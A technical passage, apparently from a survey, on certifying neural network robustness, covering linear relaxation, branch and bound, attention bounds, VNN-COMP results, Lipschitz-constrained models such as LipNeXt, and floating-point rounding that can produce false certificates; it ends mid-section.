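The extra computation can be considerable, because CROWN needs limits for every hidden neuron and computes each with its own backward pass. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) estimates that such linear bounds require on the order of d evaluations of the network, where d is the number of inputs, which is 3,072 even for a 32 × 32 colour image. IBP requires far less computation, so it remains popular for training, where the bounds have to be recomputed at every step. CROWN is practical for certifying a single input. In 2018,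 Zhang, Weng and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

### The limit on relaxing neurons one at a time

No choice of lines can lower the example's upper bound of 3, because the line joining the ReLU's values at l and u is already the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU on that interval. At the input (1, 0), both hidden values are actually 1, but the relaxation allows each to be 1.5. Each neuron can output 1.5 at some other input, and the relaxation does not rule out both doing so at once.

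Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested how much this loosens the bounds in practice. They unified the existing methods based on linear programming in a framework where the best possible bound is the solution of a convex optimisation problem. Solving that problem exactly for many networks and images took more than 22 years of processor time. The optimal bounds were not much better than those of the fast methods, and a large gap remained between the optimal bounds and the smallest perturbations that attacks could find. Some of this gap could exist because the attacks missed smaller perturbations, but the experiment shows that better lines alone would not have closed it.

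One way past the barrier is to bound several neurons together. In the example, |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| is at most 2, so we can add the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which gives the exact answer. Useful constraints of this kind are harder to find in a large network.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) shows that we can also pass the barrier one neuron at a time, by relaxing each neuron as a function of all its inputs rather than of their weighted sum. Since x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ −1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂, even when the ReLU is zero. Likewise, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding these gives s ≤ 2, which is exact. The relaxation isn't exact in general, but the paper reports substantially more successful verifications on standard test networks.

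### Splitting neurons by sign

Branch and bound removes the approximation error by considering the two signs of a neuron's input separately. Once the sign is fixed, the ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. The verifier computes a bound for each case, discards the cases it has proved safe, and splits another neuron in each remaining case.

Suppose we want to prove that the example's score cannot reach 2.5. The bound of 3 is not enough, so we split the first neuron:

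- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and the score is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which cannot exceed 2. This case is safe.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and the bound is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3. Splitting the second neuron gives a score of either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, and neither can exceed 2.

The proof needs three final cases instead of the four possible combinations of signs, and it recovers the exact maximum of 2.

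These upper bounds hold even if we ignore the sign conditions and maximise over the whole square, but the conditions can tighten other bounds. When both neurons are active, the score is 2x₁, whose minimum over the square is −2. On this branch, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both nonnegative, so subtracting positive multiples of them from the score gives a valid lower bound. Subtracting each once gives 2x₁ − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 0, which is the true minimum. β-CROWN adds such terms to the backward pass and optimises the multiples, which lets it use the sign conditions without a general-purpose solver.

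With n unstable neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100. Good bounds let the verifier discard most combinations, many at a time, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

SAT ReLU, a set of test problems that Edoardo Manino built for the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), shows why. Each problem encodes a logical formula as a network with one hidden layer. The formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or c", and the question is whether some assignment of true (1) and false (0) to the variables makes every clause true. This problem is called 3-SAT, and no known algorithm solves it quickly for every formula.

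We can encode a 3-SAT formula in a linear probe on top of a single ReLU layer. For the clause "a or b or c", the hidden neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if all three variables are 0, and 0 if any of them is 1. (For "not a", we replace a with 1 − a.) To penalise fractional values, we give each variable x two more neurons and use the difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The probe's score is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons and all these differences. Its maximum over inputs between 0 and 1 is exactly 1 if the formula can be satisfied, and less than 1 if it cannot. A method that always found the exact maximum quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, even if it only worked for probes on a single ReLU layer.

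Typical problems are easier than the worst case. The competition's formulas have up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four verifiers solved all 100 problems.

### What attention and normalisation add

Language models are transformers, whose layers also multiply and divide quantities that depend on the input. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on such products. If x lies in [−1, 1], multiplying its interval by itself gives [−1, 1], although x² is never negative. This problem arises in attention, which determines how much each token draws on every other token. Attention takes the dot product of a "query" from one token and a "key" from another, and both change when the input changes.

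The softmax function then turns these attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Bounding each weight separately ignores this constraint. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The intervals alone allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But since the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3 if the weights are to add up to 1. The first therefore exceeds the second by at least 0.2.

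Even knowing the sum is not always enough. Suppose a probe assigns fixed scores of 2, 1 and 0 to three tokens and reports their average, weighted by softmax. If each token's attention score can be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, three methods give different upper limits:

| Method | Highest weighted average |
|---|---|
| A separate limit for each weight | 1.73 |
| Separate limits, with weights that sum to 1 | 1.42 |
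| Exact maximum over the attention scores | 1.36 |

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how to find the exact maximum quickly. The maximum always occurs with every attention score at one end of its interval. Once the tokens are sorted from highest to lowest by the value they contribute, we need to check only the combinations that set the first *k* scores to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits, for each *k*. The number of candidates therefore grows linearly with the number of tokens, while the number of corners of the box doubles with each token. They also prove that no tighter bound is possible from the intervals alone. On small image classifiers with attention, their method matched or outperformed α-CROWN and branch and bound with a fraction of the computation.

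Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its size. If the interval for that size comes close to zero, the interval for the result can become very large. With LayerNorm, however, no coordinate of a normalised d-dimensional vector can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value before the learned gain is applied. This limit is about 27.7 for the language model GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues use the limit to stop errors from growing indefinitely, but an interval that wide will seldom certify a decision.

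Their method extends affine arithmetic by describing each quantity as a polynomial in shared unknowns, which represents products exactly. For deeper layers, it approximates the preceding layers with a linear function around the unperturbed input and adds an allowance for the error. They used it to certify that the token receiving the most attention stays the same when every coordinate of every input embedding can move by up to ε. The percentages below are the share of cases each method certified. The last column gives the share in which random sampling and a gradient-based attack found no change, so the true share cannot be higher.

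| Model and layer (counted from 0) | ε | Their method | CROWN | IBP | No change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, layer 1 | 0.002 | 92.5% | 51.2% | 3.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% |

CROWN does much better than IBP on BERT-tiny but fails almost completely in layer 1 of GPT-2, where its relaxation of softmax breaks down. Intersecting the two sets of bounds, as Tang recommends, would have certified at least as many cases as IBP alone.

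For layer 1, the method estimates the error of its linear approximation by sampling and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor, so the results are weaker than proofs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also have a fully proved error bound, but they used the sampled estimate because it is tighter. Attacks on 450 combinations of input and ε found no false certificate. The results for layer 0 do not depend on sampling.

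### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The best evidence on current verifiers comes from VNN-COMP, whose organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) covers 8 teams and 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) covers 13 tools and 24 main sets.

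The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes, sign conditions, constraints on several neurons and branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors. It finished narrowly ahead of Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had AI write the software. These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
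|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifiers of sentence embeddings, 128 hidden neurons | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two ResNet image classifiers, 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet image classifier, 200 classes | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

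Verifying the collision-avoidance networks has become much faster. When researchers first did it in 2017, a single property could take days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons stable, but others let all 150,528 input values change. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly, yet 77 of their 200 problems remained undecided with a limit of 1/255 on the change to each pixel value. Their designers had already replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear map once training ends.

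None of these results is a certified accuracy, because some of the sets leave out easy problems. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the ResNet and transformer sets, and it removed images that a basic form of CROWN could certify. From the transformer set, it also removed images for which an attack succeeded, so the set has almost no known counterexamples. A false proof there would probably go unnoticed, as Ladner and colleagues warn. This makes it hard to interpret the result of a tool called ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool. ACT received penalties for ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems.

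A separate test gives a better idea of how much computing time it takes to certify a whole dataset. Konstantin Kaulen used α,β-CROWN to check 10,000 test images on each of six networks trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 checks timed out, using almost 35 days of computing time without a result.

| CIFAR-10 network | Pixel change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
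|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide seven-layer | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Seven-layer | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide seven-layer | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

In the first row, ordinary accuracy is 4.3 percentage points higher than with AD-CERT, and certified accuracy is 0.9 points higher. At 2/255, the wide network appears less robust than the narrower one, but this may be because the verifier left some images undecided. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower one.

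The sentence classifiers in the competition come closest to a probe on a language model. Each is a small network that reads a 30-dimensional embedding of a sentence. One detects people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot, and the other handles medical queries. For each sentence, researchers generated variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, and drew the smallest box containing their embeddings. α,β-CROWN found a misclassified point in 61% of the boxes. Such a point may not correspond to any real sentence, because most of a box lies between and beyond the variants' embeddings. If the small network were a linear probe, the interval formula would solve each problem exactly with one sum over 30 coordinates.

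These certificates begin at the embedding, so they do not cover the language model that produces it. Covering a whole language model is much harder. For GPT-2 at ε = 0.002, Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that they could certify in 45 of 50 cases that the predicted next word stays ahead of the other 19 most likely candidates. The number fell to 20 of 50 when they included the full vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. These results also rely on the sampled error estimate.

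The perturbations are also much smaller than a change of wording. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) points out that a certificate on embeddings covers every synonym substitution that stays within ε. But Zhang, Huang and colleagues calculate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificate does not cover even one substitution.

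Better verifiers would not be enough to certify that predictions stay the same when the wording changes, because they often don't. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced a single word in each sentence with a synonym, and GPT-2's predicted next word changed in 21% of cases. A probe's decision might be more stable than the next word, since many activations can lie on the same side of its boundary.

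To certify a probe in a deep layer against changes in the text, we need a set that provably contains every activation those changes can produce. Ladner and Althoff report that a set of inputs often grows too large to be useful as it passes through attention and the other layers, and that verifiers cannot yet handle a full language model. Verifiers can handle single components, including some from Llama 3.2 1B. For these components, Ladner and Althoff build the set of activations from examples, so the set is not guaranteed to contain every activation that the permitted wording changes could cause.

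Ladner and Althoff propose to close this gap by verifying one block at a time. Each block gets a box of permitted inputs, and the verifier proves that the block's outputs stay inside the next block's box. If this holds for every block, the guarantee extends from the text to the probe, and the exact interval formula then bounds the score over the last box. Using boxes brings back the wrapping effect at every block, so the boxes may have to grow quickly with depth. They have not yet completed this chain of proofs for GPT-2. At layer 6, the box they can verify is about five times too small.

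## Lipschitz constants as a bound for the whole model

A Lipschitz constant K bounds the whole model at once, without following a set of inputs through every layer as verifiers do. It limits how far the score f can move per unit of change in the input: |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ K‖δ‖₂ for every x and δ. If the threshold is zero, no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can flip the decision. Once K is known, certifying an input takes one run of the model and one division. Because K must cover the steepest change in f anywhere, the certified radius is often much smaller than the smallest perturbation that would flip the decision.

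### The probe as the simplest case

The Lipschitz constant of a linear probe is ‖w‖2, so |f(x)|/K is the exact ℓ2 radius derived earlier, 0.655 for the example probe. (For other norms, the constant is the dual norm of w.)

The radius is exact because the score falls at the same rate all the way to the boundary. Most nonlinear functions fall more slowly than K for part of the way, as the example probe's probability does. The sigmoid has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, so the probability's constant is at most 2.291/4 = 0.573. The probability of 0.818 is 0.318 above the 0.5 threshold, which gives a radius of 0.318/0.573 = 0.555. This radius is sound but smaller than the exact 0.655, because the sigmoid is steepest at the threshold and flatter everywhere else. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) points out that earlier work gave the sigmoid's constant as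 1, which would reduce the radius to 0.139.

With several classes, one score can fall while another rises, so their difference can change by up to √2 times the distance the score vector moves. The general radius is therefore the top score's lead over the second-highest score, divided by √2·K. In the earlier example with classes A, B and C, K is 3.21 and the lead is 0.5, so the radius is 0.110. The earlier formula, which has a separate constant for each pair of classes, gives the exact ℓ2 radius of 0.277.

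### Multiplying the constants of the layers

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer Wx + a is the spectral norm (largest singular value) of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1, because it never moves two numbers further apart. If the layers beneath a probe have constants K₁, …, K_L, a perturbation of size ε moves the activation by at most K₁ × … × K_L × ε, and the score by at most ‖w‖₂ times that amount.

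This product can be far too large. Take the layer diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, followed by a probe with weights (0, 1). The layer's spectral norm is 10 and ‖w‖₂ is 1, so the product is 10. But the score is x₂, whose true constant is 1, so the certified radius is ten times too small. The product is exact only if the probe's weights point along the direction the layer stretches most, and here the probe gives that direction zero weight.

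In the earlier example, W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] is followed by weights w = (1, 1), and the spectral norm of W and ‖w‖2 are both √2. Their product, 2, is exactly the Lipschitz constant of the score, which is 2x₁. W is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, so it stretches every vector by the same factor, and the product would be exact for any w.

Adding a ReLU after this layer gives the small network from the previous section. At the input (0, 0), with perturbations of ℓ2 norm at most 1, the product bound puts the score in [−2, 2]. The upper limit is exact and tighter than those from linear relaxation (2.41) and IBP (2.83). The lower limit is looser than IBP's exact limit of 0, because a Lipschitz constant bounds increases and decreases by the same amount and does not account for a sum of ReLUs never being negative.

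Mismatches between layers compound with depth. Luo and colleagues describe an estimate by Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman for networks in which each layer stretches its input mainly along one direction, and these directions are unrelated from layer to layer. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants then overstates the network's constant by a factor of about π for each additional layer, or about 30,000 for ten layers. In trained networks the directions are not independent, so the real factor can differ.

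### Why designers use orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1, and for a stack of orthogonal matrices the product of these constants is exact at any depth. Rotations don't change the size of an ℓ2 ball, but they enlarge the boxes IBP uses, so these stacks are among the worst cases for IBP.

If every layer beneath a linear probe has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, then |s|/‖w‖2 is a certified radius for the model's input as well as for the activation. Although this radius is exact for the activation, it may underestimate the largest safe radius for the input.

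Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train such layers:

- Add a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. This brings W close to orthogonal but does not guarantee that its constant is at most 1.
- Compute W from unrestricted parameters with a formula whose result always has a spectral norm of at most 1. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ.
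- Start with an orthogonal W and change the optimiser so that every step leads to another orthogonal matrix.

The nonlinear functions between the layers also affect how tight the bound is. ReLU loosens it by discarding negative values, which shrinks the differences between vectors. Many designs instead use functions that preserve length, such as sorting pairs of coordinates or taking absolute values.

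Scaling down a model's scores shrinks its Lipschitz constant K and its margins by the same factor, so the certified radii stay the same, as with a linear probe. A small constant therefore does not guarantee a large radius. Training has to enlarge the margin relative to K, for instance with a loss that stays positive until the correct class's margin exceeds √2Kε. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 was enough to erase it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

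Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 2,000 test images in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They trained two small networks to the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 45%, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound stayed more accurate as the attacks grew stronger.

### Global and local constants

A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, while a local one holds only in a region around one input. A local constant can be much smaller, but it cannot certify a radius that extends beyond its region.

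The small ReLU network has a global constant of 2. At the input (0, 3), its score is 3, and only the first ReLU is active within a distance of 2.12. Within that distance, the score is x₁ + x₂, so the local constant is √2. If the alarm threshold is 2.5, the margin is 0.5. The global constant then gives a certified radius of 0.25, and the local constant gives the exact radius, about 0.354.

Computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard in general, so practical methods trade tightness for speed. Luo and colleagues compare the main ones:

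| Method | Type | How it works | Cost and tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | Global | Multiplies the layers' constants | Very cheap, usually loose |
| LipSDP | Global | Solves one optimisation problem that limits the slopes of all the neurons together | Tighter, but expensive for large networks |
| Fast-Lip | Local | Finds which ReLUs can switch, then bounds each coordinate of the gradient | Moderate cost, still an overestimate |
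| CLEVER | Local | Extrapolates from gradients at sampled points | Often close, but can be too low, so it certifies nothing |
| LipMIP | Local | Uses integer programming to find the exact constant for ℓ1 or ℓ∞ | Feasible only for small networks |

An exact local constant doesn't necessarily give an exact certified radius, contrary to what Luo and colleagues write. Suppose the input to the small ReLU network is (0, 0) and the threshold is −0.5. The score is never negative, so it can never cross the threshold. But the exact local constant is 2, which certifies a radius of only 0.25.

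The usual way to compute a spectral norm is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ so that it turns towards the direction W stretches most. The estimates approach the true value from below. For diag(10, 1), whose spectral norm is 10, starting from (1, 1) gives 7.1 and then 9.9995. Stopping early therefore makes K too small and the certified radius too large. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, recommends Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. He also shows that Lipschitz bounds are not loose enough to absorb rounding errors when the network runs.

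A global constant has the advantage of being computed only once, whereas a local constant has to be recomputed for every input. With a global constant, Murray certifies each input in milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and his tests include a dataset of 500,000 inputs.

### Attention has no global constant

The product bound requires every layer to have a finite Lipschitz constant, and standard attention doesn't have one. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves this for every ℓp norm. This happens because attention scores are dot products between tokens, so how much the scores change when one token changes depends on the size of another.

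Their argument is easiest to follow with three single-number tokens, 0, R and −R, and with the query, key and value weights all set to 1. The first token's dot product with every token is zero, so it attends to all three equally and its output is their average, 0. If it moves slightly above zero, its attention shifts towards R and away from −R. The output then changes at a rate of 2R²/3 + 1/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Since R can be as large as we like, no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every input.

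Limiting the size of the inputs makes the constant finite. The bounds that Luo and colleagues collect grow with the square of the input's size and with the number of tokens. Layer normalisation limits the size of attention's inputs, but it has no global Lipschitz constant either, because its output can change arbitrarily fast when its input's coordinates are nearly equal.

Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and computing the query and key with the same weights. This "L2 attention" has a finite Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of tokens n, but their ℓ2 bound on it grows roughly as √n log n. For one 64-dimensional head whose weight matrices all have a spectral norm of 1, the bound is about 74 at 1,000 tokens. The bound for a model with many such layers would be a product of factors of that size.

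A transformer also adds each block's output to its input, so the combined step has a Lipschitz constant of up to 1 plus the block's own. With 32 blocks of constant 1, the product of these bounds is 2³², about 4 billion. Newhouse and colleagues avoid this growth by taking a weighted average of the input and the block's output, which has a constant of at most 1 if the block does. They also scale down the attention scores, remove layer normalisation and limit the spectral norms of the weights throughout training.

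They tested this design on language models with 145 million parameters. A model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to relax the limits on the weights until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴ and train on four times as much text. With a bound that large, even a margin of one million would give a certified radius of 10⁻²⁵⁸.

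The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound and 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. But small activations on ordinary text do not limit how fast the output can change, so they do not prove that the constant is smaller.

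Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image or text. They describe LipsLev, a convolutional text classifier that measures perturbations by edit distance, the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. One run of the model certifies a number of edits, so there is no need to relate an ε on embeddings to real changes in the text.

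### LipNeXt

The largest models with useful Lipschitz certificates classify images and contain no attention. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one and two billion parameters in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Earlier networks of this kind had mostly stopped improving at much smaller sizes.

Their optimiser moves each weight matrix directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. An exact step requires a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of compute, but large models are trained in such small steps that a few terms of its series are usually enough. This leaves small errors, so after each pass through the data the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

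The networks must also combine information from neighbouring positions in the image. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, wrapping around at the image's edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image, possibly with its sign reversed. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts, moving a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of four directions. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. The nonlinear step takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

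The table shows the results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each ℓ2 perturbation size, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier networks with Lipschitz certificates.

| Network | Parameters | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
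| BRONet, with extra generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These perturbations are small. In a 224 × 224 colour image, an ℓ2 change of 1 could move one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum. The same change spread evenly over the image would alter each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

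At ε = 1, the two-billion-parameter model classifies 41.0% of images correctly but certifies 22.4%. It classifies the other 18.6% correctly, but with a certified radius below 1. Some of these images may have a misclassified neighbour within that distance, while others may be robust but have a radius that the Lipschitz bound understates. The robust accuracy therefore lies between 22.4% and 41.0%. Adversarial attacks could lower the upper limit, but Hu and colleagues do not report any. At ε = 36/255, the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy is 15.8 points.

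Training for larger radii also lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. In models with two billion parameters, this accuracy fell from 57.0% to 41.0% when the training radius ε was raised from 36/255 to 1.

Scale helped much more at ε = 1 than at ε = 36/255. At 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet by only half a point with 23 times as many parameters. BRONet used extra generated images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes at ε = 1, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Greater depth stopped helping at about 64 layers.

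Certified accuracy is much higher on easier data. A LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images added to the training set, reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.7% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255.

LipNeXt's ImageNet results, published in January 2026, still appear to be the best for a deterministic Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues cite no later results in their October review. For ℓ2 perturbations, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names only one other approach as state of the art, randomized smoothing, which certifies by sampling.

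## Rounding errors in computed certificates

The certificates above hold in exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. For a linear probe, the score, the norm of the weights and their quotient can all be slightly wrong. If the errors make the computed radius too large, the certificate is false.

The example probe's ℓ2 radius is 1.5/√5.25 = 0.65465…, which rounds to 0.655. A perturbation of length 0.6548 pointing directly against w is within the rounded radius, but it lowers the score by 1.5003 and flips the decision. Computer arithmetic introduces the same kind of error at about the eighth significant digit in 32-bit and the sixteenth in 64-bit.

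Exact radii are especially vulnerable to rounding errors because any upward error puts a perturbation that flips the decision within the certified radius. If a method underestimates the radius by 20%, its certificate remains valid after a small upward error.

### Attacks on exact certificates

Jin and colleagues showed that an attacker can find these false certificates systematically. Their attack moves the input towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries thousands of variations of this perturbation, changing each coordinate by at most two representable numbers. The attack succeeds if a variation flips the decision and has a norm no larger than the computed radius.

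The norm of the perturbation also has to be computed, so two tests were used. The weaker test computes the norm in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which may underestimate it slightly. The stronger test uses an upper bound on the true norm, so a success cannot come from underestimating the norm.

In attacks on 10,000 random linear classifiers in each dimension up to 100, the success rate levelled off as the dimension grew, at about 50% under the weaker test and 5% under the stronger one. The rate under the weaker test is about 50% because the attack works only when the computed radius is too large, and rounding makes it too large about as often as too small.

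Trained classifiers were less vulnerable. A support vector machine was trained for each of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits and attacked on about 2,000 images. The weaker test found violations for 44 of the 45 classifiers, on up to 23.24% of images. The stronger test found them for 11 classifiers, on at most 0.16% of images. In one case, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed norm of the perturbation was 333.6087764918924, just below the computed radius of 333.6087764918925.

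A discrepancy that small has no practical effect on an ordinary image, but it means that the printed radius is not a proven bound. The radius alone also does not show whether the error is small.

Rounding errors also cause verifiers for deep networks to issue false certificates. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) had already reported false results from two of these verifiers. Jin and colleagues took an ordinarily trained network and found perturbed versions of 9,671 MNIST images that it misclassified. For 1,531 of those images, a verifier based on integer programming wrongly certified that no perturbation of the same size could change the network's classification.

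### Rounding outwards

Subtracting the same small constant from every radius isn't sound, because the rounding error depends on the size of the numbers and on how many operations the computer performs. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with weights of 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ and with inputs and an offset of 3.3 × 10⁹. Its computed radius was wrong by as much as 1,000. That error is tiny compared with the radius itself, which is above 10¹⁶, but it is larger than any constant that would seem reasonable for the MNIST classifiers.

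Subtracting a fixed percentage fails too, because large terms can cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 if the computer adds from left to right, since 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The correct answer is 1, so the relative error is 100%.

Interval arithmetic with outward rounding keeps the certificate valid despite rounding errors. After each operation, the program rounds the interval's lower end down and its upper end up, so the true result stays inside. With three significant digits, √5.25 for the example probe lies in [2.29, 2.30], and dividing 1.5 by this interval gives [0.652, 0.656]. The program reports the lower end, 0.652, which is below the true radius.

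With this change, the attacks on random linear classifiers stopped working in every dimension and under both tests.

A linear probe can also be certified without rounding. Every floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a program can calculate s and w·w exactly in integer arithmetic. It can then certify an ℓ2 limit ε by checking that s² is greater than ε²(w·w), which avoids the square root and the division.

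### The deployed model also rounds

Both repairs guarantee that the reported radius does not exceed the real-number radius, but they do not cover rounding when the probe scores a perturbed input. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that because of such rounding, the deployed network computes a different function from the real-number network, so verifiers prove facts about the wrong function.

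Interval arithmetic can fail to bound a deployed program's output if the program adds numbers in a different order. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, interval arithmetic that subtracts the two large numbers first returns exactly [1, 1]. This is correct for real numbers, but a program that adds from left to right in single precision returns 0. Parallel hardware can also change the order of additions from one run to the next. Interval arithmetic is guaranteed to bound the deployed result only if we know which order gives the lowest or highest value. Szász and colleagues used these differences to build networks that misbehave only under a particular order or precision, and the networks fooled every verifier tested.

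Rounding can also produce false Lipschitz certificates, even though these certificates usually understate the radius. Murray tested this with a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions, so only the network's own execution involved rounding. For each of three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, he found 30 false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii normally used for these models, 0.141 to 0.3, a search from every certified test image found none.

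Murray then added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and chose output offsets that cancel it. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and offsets do not affect the Lipschitz constant. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the hidden values, and subtracting the constant afterwards does not restore it. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. With somewhat larger constants, he refuted 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued. The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

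Rounding errors seem unlikely to invalidate a certificate for a naturally trained model at ordinary perturbation radii. They become a practical concern if the weights come from an untrusted source, and a certifier that assumes exact real arithmetic cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Bounding the rounding error separately

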